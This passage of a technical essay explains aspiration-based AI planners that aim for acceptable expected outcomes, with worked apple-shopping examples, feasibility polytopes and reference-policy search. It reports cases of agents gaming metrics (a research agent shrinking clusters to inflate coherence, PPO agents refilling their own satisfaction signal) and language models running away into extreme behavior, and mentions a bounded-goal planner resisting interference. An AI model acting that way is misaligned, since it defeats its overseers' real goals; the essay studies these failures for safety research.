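# Multi-criteria aspiration sets and secondary safety criteria in planners that do not maximize

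## Planners that aim for acceptable outcomes instead of the best one

An AI planner is a program that chooses a course of action using a model of how the world responds to its actions. Most planners try to maximize a score, but an aspiration-based planner accepts any plan whose average outcome falls within a set of acceptable outcomes. Many plans usually qualify, and designers hope to improve safety by having the planner choose among them using secondary criteria, which are rules that are not part of the goal itself. For example, the planner can favor plans that have predictable results or disturb little. It is an open question whether secondary criteria keep a planner away from extreme behavior (actions or outcomes near the limits of what it could bring about) or reintroduce optimization in another form.

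### States, policies and Totals

The usual mathematical model for this kind of planning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The example used to illustrate the multi-criteria design is a household robot that shops for apples. The robot starts at home and can walk to the market, take the bus or stay home. Walking always gets it there. The bus arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. "Markov" means that only the present state and action affect what happens next, so the apples on offer do not depend on how the robot got to the market.

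A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every state, possibly at random. "Take the bus, and buy two packs on arrival" is a policy. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The bus policy yields six apples two times in three and none otherwise, so its expected yield is four apples, even though no single trip yields four.

An evaluation metric is a quantity the planner tracks, here the household's stock of apples. Unlike with the reward in ordinary machine learning, nobody assumes that more is better. The Total, written τ, is the sum of the changes in the metric over one episode, such as one shopping trip. If the household also tracks the euros spent, the Total becomes a vector with two entries. A set of such vectors is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. "Four to eight apples for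 at most five euros" describes a convex set, unlike "either four apples or eight, but not six".

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) have the user state an aspiration set, a convex set of acceptable values for the expected Total τ. A policy π fulfills the aspiration if its expected Total lies in that set. They assume a finite world in which no state recurs, so the planner can compute expected Totals exactly by working backward from the end of the episode.

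The goal therefore constrains the average across trips rather than each trip. This is reasonable for groceries. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve can ask each week for 26 minus the number in stock. A surplus one week lowers the next week's request, so the errors roughly cancel over time. This doesn't work for a task that happens only once, because no later request can make up for an error.

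### Why a planner might stop short of the maximum

The case against maximizing starts from the fact that a score usually leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources and gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. They prove that if the optimization of the score converges, every attribute missing from it ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute that counts, and raise the score, so it would not have finished optimizing. For example, a robot scored only on apples would spend all the household's money on them. Whether the person ends up worse off overall also depends on how their preferences relate to the limits on what is feasible.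 Still, the theorem's result for full optimization is a reason to consider planners that stop before reaching it.

Four designs are worth keeping apart, and apples serve for all of them.

A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected value of some function of the world. For example, a maximizer sent to an orchard to pick apples harvests as many as it can.

A satisficer searches until it finds an option that reaches a threshold. Herbert Simon introduced the term into economics in 1956. A satisficer whose goal is to collect at least a certain number of apples can meet it by stripping the orchard bare. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a 2023 report on early experiments with non-maximizing agents, quotes the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer.

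Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks actions by expected value and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the distribution of actions people ordinarily take. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

An aspiration-based planner tries to make the expected value of some quantity, such as a harvest, equal a given number or fall within a given range. The range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that overshooting counts as failure. SatisfIA, the research project behind the multi-criteria design, gives the example of a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world economic output. According to the project, a satisficer still relies on a function for which higher values are better, so it remains vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency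 of a measure to become less useful as a measure once someone makes it a target.

A bounded goal can still be a bad one. A planner told to make a few trillion paperclips has a finite target, but it would still have reason to stop people from interfering. The researchers treat aspirations as one of the things safety may require, and they expect some other safeguard to reject tasks that conflict with what other people want.

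### From learning to planning

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, which the institute hosts. SatisfIA's work began with learning agents. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* came out of a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised. It adapts Q-learning, in which a program estimates from trial and error how much reward each action will eventually lead to. The adapted agents used those estimates to aim for a chosen average return. They did fairly well on multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among levers with random payouts) but fell short in more complex environments.

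The failure came from inaccurate estimates. A maximizing learner chooses correctly as long as it ranks the best action highest, even if all its estimates are far too low, but an agent that has to hit a target value needs the estimates themselves to be accurate. The main algorithm in the report also had to learn three estimates for each action at once, each affecting the others through the agent's behavior. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents took maximizing actions and overshot their targets. Later they compensated by avoiding reward toward the end of each episode, which produces the right average through undesirable behavior.

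Heitzig then set learning aside and assumed that the agent already has a good probabilistic model of the world, from which it can calculate the values it needs. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the team's forum posts on this planning version, most of them from April 2024. The posts start with a single metric and a target number, then widen the target to an interval. The post *Outlook* sketches how to extend this to several metrics, with convex sets as targets.

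Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver turned the sketch into a full algorithm. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* appeared in August 2024, and a slightly corrected version of the paper is dated 25 February 2025. Dima and colleagues prove that, if the world model is correct, the algorithm puts the expected Total inside the aspiration set whenever some policy can do so. The time needed to prepare an episode grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. They place their kind of goal between two others. A decision transformer, a neural network that produces actions meant to yield a requested return, aims at one number on one scale, which they consider too narrow for many tasks. Active inference aims at an entire probability distribution of observations, which they find too wide to study easily. They also propose several safety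 criteria for choosing actions, but their numerical experiments test how much computation the algorithm needs, not how those criteria affect behavior.

The aspiration work has progressed little since. SatisfIA's undated home page describes a team of about 15 part-time volunteers that is looking for funding. As of June 2026, Heitzig's list of forum posts included none about aspirations after July 2024. For the January to April 2026 round of AI Safety Camp, an online program in which teams work on safety projects, Heitzig proposed a different design in which agents "softly" maximize a measure of long-term human power.

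*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a person's power as, roughly, the number of different goals the person could attain. In a small grid world, a robot with an objective based on this measure learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs, without any information about which square the person wanted to reach. The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the power measure from axioms and has the robot choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's power value. A finite parameter controls how steeply the probability rises. An infinite value would make the robot fully maximize the measure. Heitzig and Potham advise against this because the measure "will almost certainly miss some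 subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, which full maximization could then drive to undesirable values.

This is a change of principle. In 2024 the project's leading hypothesis was that a highly capable AI must not aim to maximize any function of the state of the world, and long-term human power is such a function. The new design still avoids full maximization, but it does give the AI a quantity to increase. The newer papers don't refute the aspiration-based planner, but its lead researcher now publishes mostly on other work.

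### Any achievable average, by tossing a coin

Suppose the household asks for 2.5 apples on average. The highest expected Total of any policy is 6 (walk and buy two packs), and the lowest is 0 (stay at home). The robot can toss a biased coin before it sets out, then follow the maximizing policy throughout with probability p or the minimizing policy throughout with probability 1 − p. The expected Total is then 6p, so p = 5/12 gives 2.5.

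The same recipe works for any single metric. If V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest achievable expected Totals, and e is a target between them, the planner sets

p = (e − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

With several metrics, a lottery over a few policies replaces the coin. This proves that a planner with a correct model can meet every achievable target, but acting on such a lottery can be catastrophic. In the researchers' example, a planner must return Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, and its metric is global mean temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and setting off a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities calculated so that the expected temperature is exactly right. The actual temperature would be disastrous either way.

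Narrowing the aspiration set does not help, because the coin toss can already meet a single-point aspiration. The planner could instead toss a coin at every step to choose between the available action that increases the Total most and the one that decreases it most. The Total might then stay moderate over a long episode, but each action would be extreme, and the behavior would probably fluctuate more and be harder to predict than with one initial toss.

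Adding metrics helps when the user can foresee the harm. Dima and colleagues note that a metric can record whether an event has happened, so that its expected value is the event's probability. A user could therefore cap the probabilities of an ice age and of a runaway greenhouse effect. That would rule out the lottery between these two extremes, but not lotteries over extremes that the user did not think to list.

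So a planner can meet its goal perfectly while doing almost anything, and the apple trip is small enough to show how much room there is. Each of the following policies has an expected Total of 2.5 apples:

| Policy | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 apples | Chance of 6 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin: walk and buy two packs (5/12), or stay at home (7/12) | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Take the bus; on arrival buy one pack (3/4) or two packs (1/4) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
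| Walk and buy one pack (5/6), or stay at home (1/6) | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |

The first policy, the coin toss, leaves the household without apples more than half the time, while the third comes within half an apple of the target five times out of six. Both policies meet the aspiration of 2.5 apples, so even a proof that the planner always fulfills its aspirations would not show which one it will choose. The planner needs a criterion besides the goal to choose the third policy over the first.

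## Choosing the metrics and writing down the acceptable set

To give an aspiration-based planner a task, a user decides which quantities it should track and which average values of them are acceptable. Dima and colleagues use the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro each. The metrics are the number of oranges o, the number of apples a and the cost c in euros. The aspiration set is

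{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

The acceptable set includes six oranges and four apples for eight euros, but not nine apples for five euros, because the count is wrong and a good price doesn't make up for that.

### What the shape of the set expresses

Designers often combine several metrics into a single score by taking a weighted sum. In the fruit example, a large enough saving could then make up for any number of missing apples. The aspiration-based planner never adds up its metrics, so the user has to build any trade-offs into the shape of the acceptable set. The set in the example lets an orange replace an apple because only their total matters, but no saving can make up for a missing piece of fruit. If the household instead accepted eight to twelve pieces, the condition c ≤ o + a would become a sloping edge of the set, and each extra piece would raise the budget by one euro.

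The set allows more than the sentence it translates. Because the count is always ten, the price condition only limits the total to ten euros. One orange at five euros and nine apples at fifty cents each would meet it. To limit the price of every item, the user would need another metric, such as the number of items that cost more than one euro. The set also has no lower limit on cost, so ten free apples are acceptable whether they were a gift or stolen.

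A single objective may need several metrics. To make a cup of tea, for example, a planner might have to track the amount of water, its temperature and the strength of the tea. Aspiration sets also don't all have to come from a person. Dima and colleagues point out that a high-level planner can split a complex job into subtasks and pass each one down as an aspiration set, even if the whole job is to maximize something.

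Changing a metric's units, such as from euros to cents, leaves most of the method unchanged, but it affects the search for reference policies (the few precomputed policies the planner uses to find out what it can achieve) and some of the secondary criteria. For example, if a criterion penalizes the variance of the Total, the variance in cost would have 10,000 times as much weight in cents as in euros.

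### Why the set has to be convex

The planner doesn't control which state follows an action, so it needs an aspiration for each possible next state. Dima and colleagues start from shifted copies of the current set, one for each of these states. Weighted by probability, the shifts average to zero, so the copies average to the original set if that set is convex.

Suppose two next states are equally likely and the household accepts any number of apples from four to eight. If the planner gets four in one state and eight in the other, the average is six, which is acceptable. If the household accepted only four or eight, the same plan would still get an acceptable number in each state, but its average of six would be unacceptable. The same problem arises when the planner itself randomizes between two actions.

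A user can still express an either-or requirement by using a metric that records whether an event occurs, in this case that the trip ends with exactly four or exactly eight apples. The user can then require the event's probability to be at least 0.95, which is a convex condition on that probability.

Dima and colleagues describe a general form for goals of this kind. With d events, of which the first k are wanted and the others unwanted, the aspiration set is the box

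[α, 1]^k × [0, β]^(d−k).

Each wanted event must have a probability of at least α, and each unwanted event a probability of at most β. The exponents count how often each interval repeats. For the apple trip, the wanted event might be that at least three apples reach the household. The unwanted events might be that the robot spends more than ten euros and that it knocks somebody over. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the box is [0.9, 1] × [0, 0.01] × [0, 0.01]. The first interval alone limits the robot's choice of transport. The bus gets it to the market only two times in three, so even a robot that never stays at home can take the bus on at most three trips in ten.

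The events may overlap or depend on one another, as long as some policy can meet all the limits at once. A box allows no trade-offs, unlike the sloping edge in the fruit example, so a more reliable supply of apples doesn't raise the limit on knocking people over.

### Hazards without a metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing attributes does not apply to a planner that stops short of full optimization, but the aspiration set still places no limit on hazards that its metrics leave out. If trampled flowerbeds are not among the metrics, a route through the neighbor's garden fulfills the aspiration as well as one along the pavement.

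*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that was improving a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found it could easily raise its metric, cluster coherence, by making the clusters ever finer. The deep levels then had one item per cluster, which made the hierarchy unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a usability metric. Even so, none of 15 runs, with more than 150 iterations in total, met all three usability criteria at once.

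That agent was a maximizer. A ceiling on coherence would have removed some of the pressure toward tiny clusters, but it would not have required the hierarchy to be usable. The 15 failed runs also illustrate how each added metric can make the acceptable set impossible to reach, so a planner has to check that the set is achievable before it starts.

### A point, an interval or a full-dimensional set

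The user also has to decide how much leeway to allow. SatisfIA's argument for leeway compares how many policies fulfill each kind of goal, and the apple trip is small enough to do the count. A policy without memory consists of three numbers: the probability w of walking, the probability b of taking the bus, and the probability q of buying two packs at the market. Together these policies fill a three-dimensional solid, and the expected Total of each is

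3(w + 2b/3)(1 + q).

| Goal | Policies that fulfill it | Dimension | Share of the solid's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many apples as possible | One: walk and buy two packs | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 2.5 apples on average | A curved surface | 2 | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 apples on average | A region with thickness | 3 | About 35% |

A maximization goal typically leaves one policy or a few nearly equivalent ones. Requiring one metric to hit an exact value leaves many policies, but it removes one dimension from the policy space, so the remaining set has no volume. Requiring the metric to fall within an interval usually leaves a set with volume. With several metrics, a single-point aspiration imposes one equation per metric and so can remove as many dimensions as there are metrics.

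The fruit-buying set falls between these cases. It contains many points, but the equation o + a = 10 makes it flat, so the policies that fulfill it have no volume. Allowing nine to eleven pieces would make the set "full-dimensional", meaning that it has thickness in every direction.

The researchers worry that hitting an exact number requires a very precise policy, and that precise policies are unusual and therefore potentially dangerous. A little leeway avoids the need for such precision and makes no practical difference to most tasks. However, the region's volume doesn't measure how many of its policies are safe, and the region includes the coin toss between staying at home and buying the maximum. The 35% figure also depends on describing policies by these three probabilities and weighting them equally.

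### Aspirations that are open at the top

A wide aspiration set can also defeat the purpose of the design. If the household asks for at least two apples, the aspiration set is the interval from 2 to 6, where 6 is the most any policy can achieve. The planner is then allowed to maximize, like the satisficer that strips the orchard, and a secondary criterion could lead it to do so. The event box has the same problem, because a limit of "at least 0.9" on the probability of success lets the planner push that probability as close to 1 as it can, by whatever means the other limits allow.

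Dima and colleagues note that their algorithm partly closes the gap by itself, because it may have to shrink the aspiration set as the episode goes on. In the apple trip, this protection depends on the route. If the robot walks, which reliably gets it to the market, its aspiration there is 3 to 6 apples, and it may still buy two packs every time. If it takes the unreliable bus, the set first has to shrink to fit the 2 to 4 apples that the bus can yield on average. When the bus arrives, the algorithm turns this into an aspiration of 3.5 to 5.5 apples, so the robot can buy two packs with a probability of at most 5/6. A user who wants to exclude the maximum should therefore write an upper limit into the set.

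Goals with several thresholds are much older than AI safety, and most of them set minimums but no maximums. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon considered choices whose payoffs have several components that the chooser cannot reduce to one. For example, someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having a rate of exchange between them. Simon proposed that an option is satisfactory if every component reaches its own threshold. He expected the thresholds to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

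Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the same years, added two-sided targets. A planner can count both shortfall and excess as deviations, then look for the option with the smallest weighted sum. This penalizes overshooting, but the planner is again minimizing a single number.

Operations researchers found a different flaw in goal programming. If the targets are modest, the method can select an option that another option beats on every criterion. Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference-point method, published in 1980, corrects this. The user sets a desired level for each criterion, and the method selects the option that does best on whichever criterion compares worst with its level. If all the levels can be met together, the method goes on to improve on them. This clearly helps a manager choosing among production plans, but it would be a fault in a planner meant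 to avoid extremes, because the planner would keep optimizing after it had met its targets.

### Whether current AI systems keep to bounded goals

A simpler approach would be to give an existing AI system a bounded goal in words and rely on it to stay within the bounds. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested how well two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, stay within such bounds over time. They ran each model through ten trials of 100 steps per task. At each step the model read a few numbers describing a simulated world, replied with the amounts to consume or harvest, and received a reward.

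In two of the tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target despite random disturbances, and the reward fell if a quantity was too high or too low. In another, the model harvested a resource that regrows more slowly when little of it is left. In the remaining task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goods, and each good earned less reward the more of it the model already had.

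Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. In a forum post about the project, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide the pattern. The failures begin at different steps, and trials in which the first quantity runs away would offset trials in which the second does. The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, does list a verdict for each model and task:

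| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Regrowing resource | Failed partially | Failed partially |
| Two goods with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed; mostly succeeded when told that balancing pays |

In one failed trial with two targets, both set at 100, GPT-4o mini began consuming more and more of the second resource at step 31, with only brief interruptions. By step 100 the second quantity was 10,978 above its target, while the first was 3 above. In another failed trial, with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a balanced harvest, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first good at every step. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other.

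Many of the failing runs began well, which suggests that the models understood the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations, including that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors this explanation but leaves open why the runaway behavior appears only with several objectives.

The evidence is limited because both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The prompts also told them to "optimise for the best rewards", so the experiment tested bounded rewards more than an instruction to stop at good enough. Still, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a known failure of language-model agents on long tasks. An aspiration-based planner with a correct world model avoids this kind of drift because it works out at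 every step what it still has to achieve.

A bounded goal can also fail without runaway behavior. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common method of learning by trial and error, received a signal of satisfied needs whose total had a proven upper limit. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the optimal policy in every setting the researchers checked. A signal that the agents could refill themselves worked worse than no signal. When resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents did the task again. The household's robot could fail in the same way if its metric were the reading on an apple counter with a reset button, and an upper limit on that reading would not prevent this.

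## Working out which outcomes are achievable

The planner checks whether it can meet an aspiration set by computing the feasibility set, which contains every expected Total that some policy can produce. The aspiration set is achievable if it overlaps the feasibility set, and the position of the overlap determines how much freedom the planner has left to apply secondary criteria.

A two-day shopping plan is small enough to work through by hand. Each day, the agent can do nothing, buy two apples for €1 at a stall, or buy four apples for €6 at a shop. The metrics are apples bought and euros spent, so the options add (0, 0), (2, 1) or (4, 6) to the Total. The goal is to buy 4 to 6 apples over the two days for at most €6, on average.

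### Working backward from the last day

On the second day the agent has one choice left. By randomizing among the three options, it can reach any weighted average of them, so the feasibility set for that day is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 6).

Each action on the first day adds its own amount to the second day's total. Doing nothing leaves the triangle where it is. Visiting the stall shifts its corners to (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 7), and visiting the shop shifts them to (4, 6), (6, 7) and (8, 12). The agent can also randomize among the three actions, which fills the gaps between the three small triangles and produces one large triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 2) and (8, 12).

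Dima and colleagues write these two steps as a pair of equations. Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let f(s, a, s′) be the change in the metrics along the way. The feasibility set after an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

and the feasibility set of a state, V(s), contains every average

Σ_a p(a) · Q(s, a)

over all the ways p of dividing the probability among the actions. At the end of the episode nothing more can change, so V contains only zero. Adding two sets means taking every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, because the agent can plan separately for each state that might come next. In the earlier apple trip, the feasibility set after boarding the bus is 2/3 · [3, 6] + 1/3 · {0}, or 2 to 4 apples.

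In the two-day plan, the goal and the large triangle overlap in a smaller triangle with corners (4, 2), (4, 6) and (5.6, 6). The goal is therefore achievable, but parts of it are not, because an average of six apples costs at least €7 and €6 buys at most 5.6 apples.

### Why each corner belongs to a maximizer

The backward calculation starts from single points and shifts, adds and fills in sets a finite number of times. Each operation turns shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners into another such shape. In a finite problem, every feasibility set is therefore a convex polytope, the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions.

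For every corner of a polygon, some straight line touches the polygon only there. That line corresponds to a weighted sum of the metrics that is largest at the corner. Finding the corner's policy is therefore an ordinary planning problem with a single score, which always has an optimal policy that neither randomizes nor remembers the past. Memory doesn't enlarge the feasibility set, because every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that visits each state and takes each action there with the same probability, and so has the same expected Total. Dima and colleagues conclude that the feasibility set is the smallest convex set containing the Totals of all deterministic, memoryless policies, known as their convex hull.

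In the shopping plan, the corner (4, 2) corresponds to visiting the stall on both days. A household that valued an apple at between €0.50 and €2.50 and maximized value minus cost would choose this policy. It would go to the shop twice if apples were worth more than €2.50 and stay at home if they were worth less than €0.50. No valuation would make a point inside the triangle the best one, so a target there cannot come from maximizing a weighted sum.

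Some deterministic policies give Totals that are not corners. The two days allow nine fixed plans, which produce six different Totals, and only three of those are corners. For example, going to the stall one day and the shop the next gives (6, 7), which is halfway along an edge.

Similar results hold for problems that never end. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable long-term returns form a convex polytope and that deterministic policies can reach its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that long-run average costs also form a convex polytope.

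### The cost of listing every corner

A planner could store each feasibility set as a list of corners, but the list can become very long. One way to see why is to describe a policy by its occupation measure, which gives the probability, at each step, that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, show that a set of non-negative numbers is a valid occupation measure if it meets two kinds of linear condition. The numbers for the first step must match the starting probabilities, and the probability flowing into each state must equal the probability flowing out. Dividing the number for one action by the sum for all actions in that state at that step gives the probability that the policy takes that action.

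The valid occupation measures also form a polytope. If every policy can reach every state at every step, Mifrani and Noll find that this polytope has exactly one corner for each deterministic policy. The number of corners is then the product of the numbers of actions in each state, raised to the power of the number of decisions. The shopping plan has 3² = 9 corners. A problem with ten states, three actions in each and ten decisions has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

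The expected Total is a weighted sum of the numbers in the occupation measure, so the feasibility set is a projection of the larger polytope of occupation measures onto the few dimensions of the metrics. Many corners disappear in this projection, as when nine become three in the shopping plan, but too many can remain. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) constructs problems with two objectives where the number of corners on the Pareto curve alone grows as n^Ω(log n), faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n. The Pareto curve is the part of the boundary where one objective cannot improve unless the other gets worse. According to *MDPs with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, two metrics are enough to cause this growth even if each only records the probability of reaching some state, as the event probabilities in the previous section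 do.

Linear programming avoids listing the corners. A linear program is a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, and fast solvers exist. To test whether a goal is achievable, the planner can combine the conditions on the occupation measure with the inequalities that define the aspiration set. The solver then either finds a policy that fulfills the aspiration or proves that there is none. For the problem with 5 × 10⁴⁷ corners, Mifrani and Noll's formulation has only 310 unknowns and 110 equations. However, the solver returns only one policy, and applying secondary criteria requires knowing which other policies would also achieve the goal.

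Researchers in probabilistic model checking, who verify the behavior of systems that involve chance, often approximate the set instead. The method in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* repeatedly maximizes different weighted sums of the objectives. Each round gives an achievable point and an upper limit on that sum for any policy. In the shopping plan, maximizing apples minus euros yields the point (4, 2) and proves that no policy scores above 2 on that sum. The points found so far enclose a region that is achievable, and the limits rule out everything beyond them. The calculation can stop once the target is inside the achievable region or beyond one of the limits.

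Much of this work computes only the Pareto curve, because its users want as much as possible of every objective. An aspiration-based planner also needs the rest of the achievable set, since an acceptable Total may lie anywhere in it.

### Why a few policies are enough

Any point in a polygon lies in some triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners. Carathéodory's theorem generalizes this to d dimensions, where d + 1 corners are enough. With d metrics, a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies can therefore produce any achievable expected Total, however many corners the feasibility set has.

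Main and Randour (2025) prove in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that any achievable vector of expected payoffs on d metrics can be achieved by mixing at most d + 1 pure strategies, which never randomize but may use memory. The result also applies to infinite problems, provided that every strategy has a finite expected payoff on each metric. If the aim is only to match or exceed the vector, d pure strategies are enough.

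They illustrate the need for mixing with a commuter who wants to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 minutes on average. The bicycle always takes 30 minutes. A strike makes the train unreliable. In the version that Main (2024), in *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals*, presented, an attempt to take the train succeeds one time in four and takes ten minutes. Otherwise the commuter loses five minutes and has to choose again. These numbers give the following results:

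| Strategy | Arrives within 40 minutes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| Try the train twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 minutes |
| Try the train three times, then cycle | 58% | 27.1 minutes |
| Keep trying the train | 87% | 25 minutes |
| Lottery: keep trying the train (1/3), or try twice and then cycle (2/3) | 96% | 26.9 minutes |

No pure strategy meets both requirements, but the lottery in the last row does. The commuter randomly picks one of two strategies before leaving home and then sticks to it. The strategies need memory because the commuter has to count the failed attempts.

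Main and Randour also show that the set of achievable payoffs need not be a polytope. In their example, an agent collects one good for some number of steps and then switches forever to another. Later gains are discounted, more steeply for the first good than for the second, so every switching time produces a new corner. If the second good's payoff is listed first, the corners begin (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and continue without end along a curve. In the finite problems that Dima and colleagues study, the achievable set cannot have infinitely many corners. Even in Main and Randour's example, a mix of three strategies reaches any achievable point.

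The requirement of finite expectations matters. Suppose an agent earns one unit for each step it waits, but must eventually leave to complete its task. If it leaves after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ..., it is certain to complete the task and its expected gain is infinite. No finite mix of pure strategies achieves both, though finite mixes can come as close as desired. Main and Randour (2026) later extended their results to problems in which the agent cannot observe the full state.

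### Reference policies and the search for them

Dima and colleagues avoid computing the feasibility sets. For d metrics, their planner stores d + 1 reference policies and calculates the expected Total of each policy from every state and after every action. In each state, these d + 1 expected Totals are the corners of a simplex, which is a segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. The planner uses this simplex in place of the true feasibility set, which contains it. They prove that the planner can still fulfill any aspiration set that overlaps the simplex of the starting state.

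The substitute is exact when there is only one metric, because the reference policies are then the minimizing and maximizing policies from the earlier coin toss. With more metrics, the planner has to search for policies whose outcomes surround its target.

The search starts from a target point x that is both acceptable and achievable. It picks a direction in the space of metrics, for example at random, and builds a deterministic policy by working backward through the states. In each state, the policy takes the action whose expected remaining Total, minus a proportionate share of x, points most nearly in that direction. The next direction is the average of the directions from the Totals found so far toward x, which steers the search toward the far side of x. Once there are at least d + 1 policies, a linear program checks whether their Totals surround x. If they do, the solver returns d + 1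 policies whose Totals surround x, and the search ends.

Suppose the target in the shopping plan is (4.8, 4.8), an average of 4.8 apples for €4.80, and the first direction is toward more apples at the same cost. The search proceeds as follows:

| Round | Policy found | Expected Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stall, then shop | (6, 7) |
| 2 | Nothing, then stall | (2, 1) |
| 3 | Stall on both days | (4, 2) |

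These three Totals surround the target, so the search ends after the minimum number of rounds. Only one of them is a corner of the feasibility set, because the search compares angles rather than the size of a weighted sum. This is also why its result can change when the user switches from euros to cents. The reference triangle covers a quarter of the feasibility set and 58% of the achievable part of the goal.

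The planner loses more freedom on the second day, when all three reference policies go to the stall or the shop. The reference triangle for that day collapses into the segment between those two options, so the planner can no longer choose to do nothing, although many policies that hit the target sometimes do nothing that day. Dima and colleagues assume that the simplices don't collapse, and expect this to hold when there are enough actions with enough possible consequences. If one reference policy instead did nothing on both days, another visited the stall on both days and the third visited the shop on both days, their triangle would be the entire feasibility set, and all three options would remain open each day. These corner policies are maximizers, which matters for safety if the planner ever has to follow them. The choice of reference policies affects how much freedom the planner has,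 even when every choice would let it meet the goal.

Each round of the search requires a pass through the whole model, so the number of rounds determines how much computation the search takes. Dima and colleagues could not prove a bound on the number of rounds, but they conjecture from simulations and a calculation that it grows in proportion to d.

The simulations used random environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action, which makes more than a million end states. At each step, every metric rose by a random amount between 0 and 1. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average number of rounds was always below 2d + 1. The environments had only two actions per state as a kind of worst case, because the policies then often miss the intended direction by a wide margin.

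The calculation assumes an undirected search, in which each new Total lies in a uniformly random direction from x. The expected number of rounds with d metrics is then exactly 2d + 1. With one metric, this is like tossing a coin until both sides have come up, which takes three tosses on average. With eight metrics, the search takes 17 rounds on average, compared with a minimum of nine.

This evidence mainly concerns targets in the middle of the feasibility set. In the simulations the target was 5 on every metric, which is the average result of ten random steps, so policies exist on all sides of it. When a target is near the boundary, few policies lie on its outer side, and the search may need many more rounds to find one.

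### Where the target sits

The position of the target also determines how many policies can hit it. In the shopping plan, a policy without memory consists of four probabilities, those of visiting the stall and the shop on each day. Three targets that all satisfy the goal leave very different numbers of them free:

| Expected Total | Position | What the policy must do | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
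| (4, 2) | Corner | Visit the stall on both days | 0 |
| (4, 6) | Edge | Average one visit to the shop, and never use the stall | 1 |
| (4.8, 4.8) | Interior | Average 1.2 visits to the stall and 0.6 to the shop | 2 |

At the corner, apples minus euros equals 2, the highest value any plan reaches. Only one plan reaches it, so giving any other plan some probability would pull the average below 2. That leaves only one policy, so secondary criteria cannot affect the choice.

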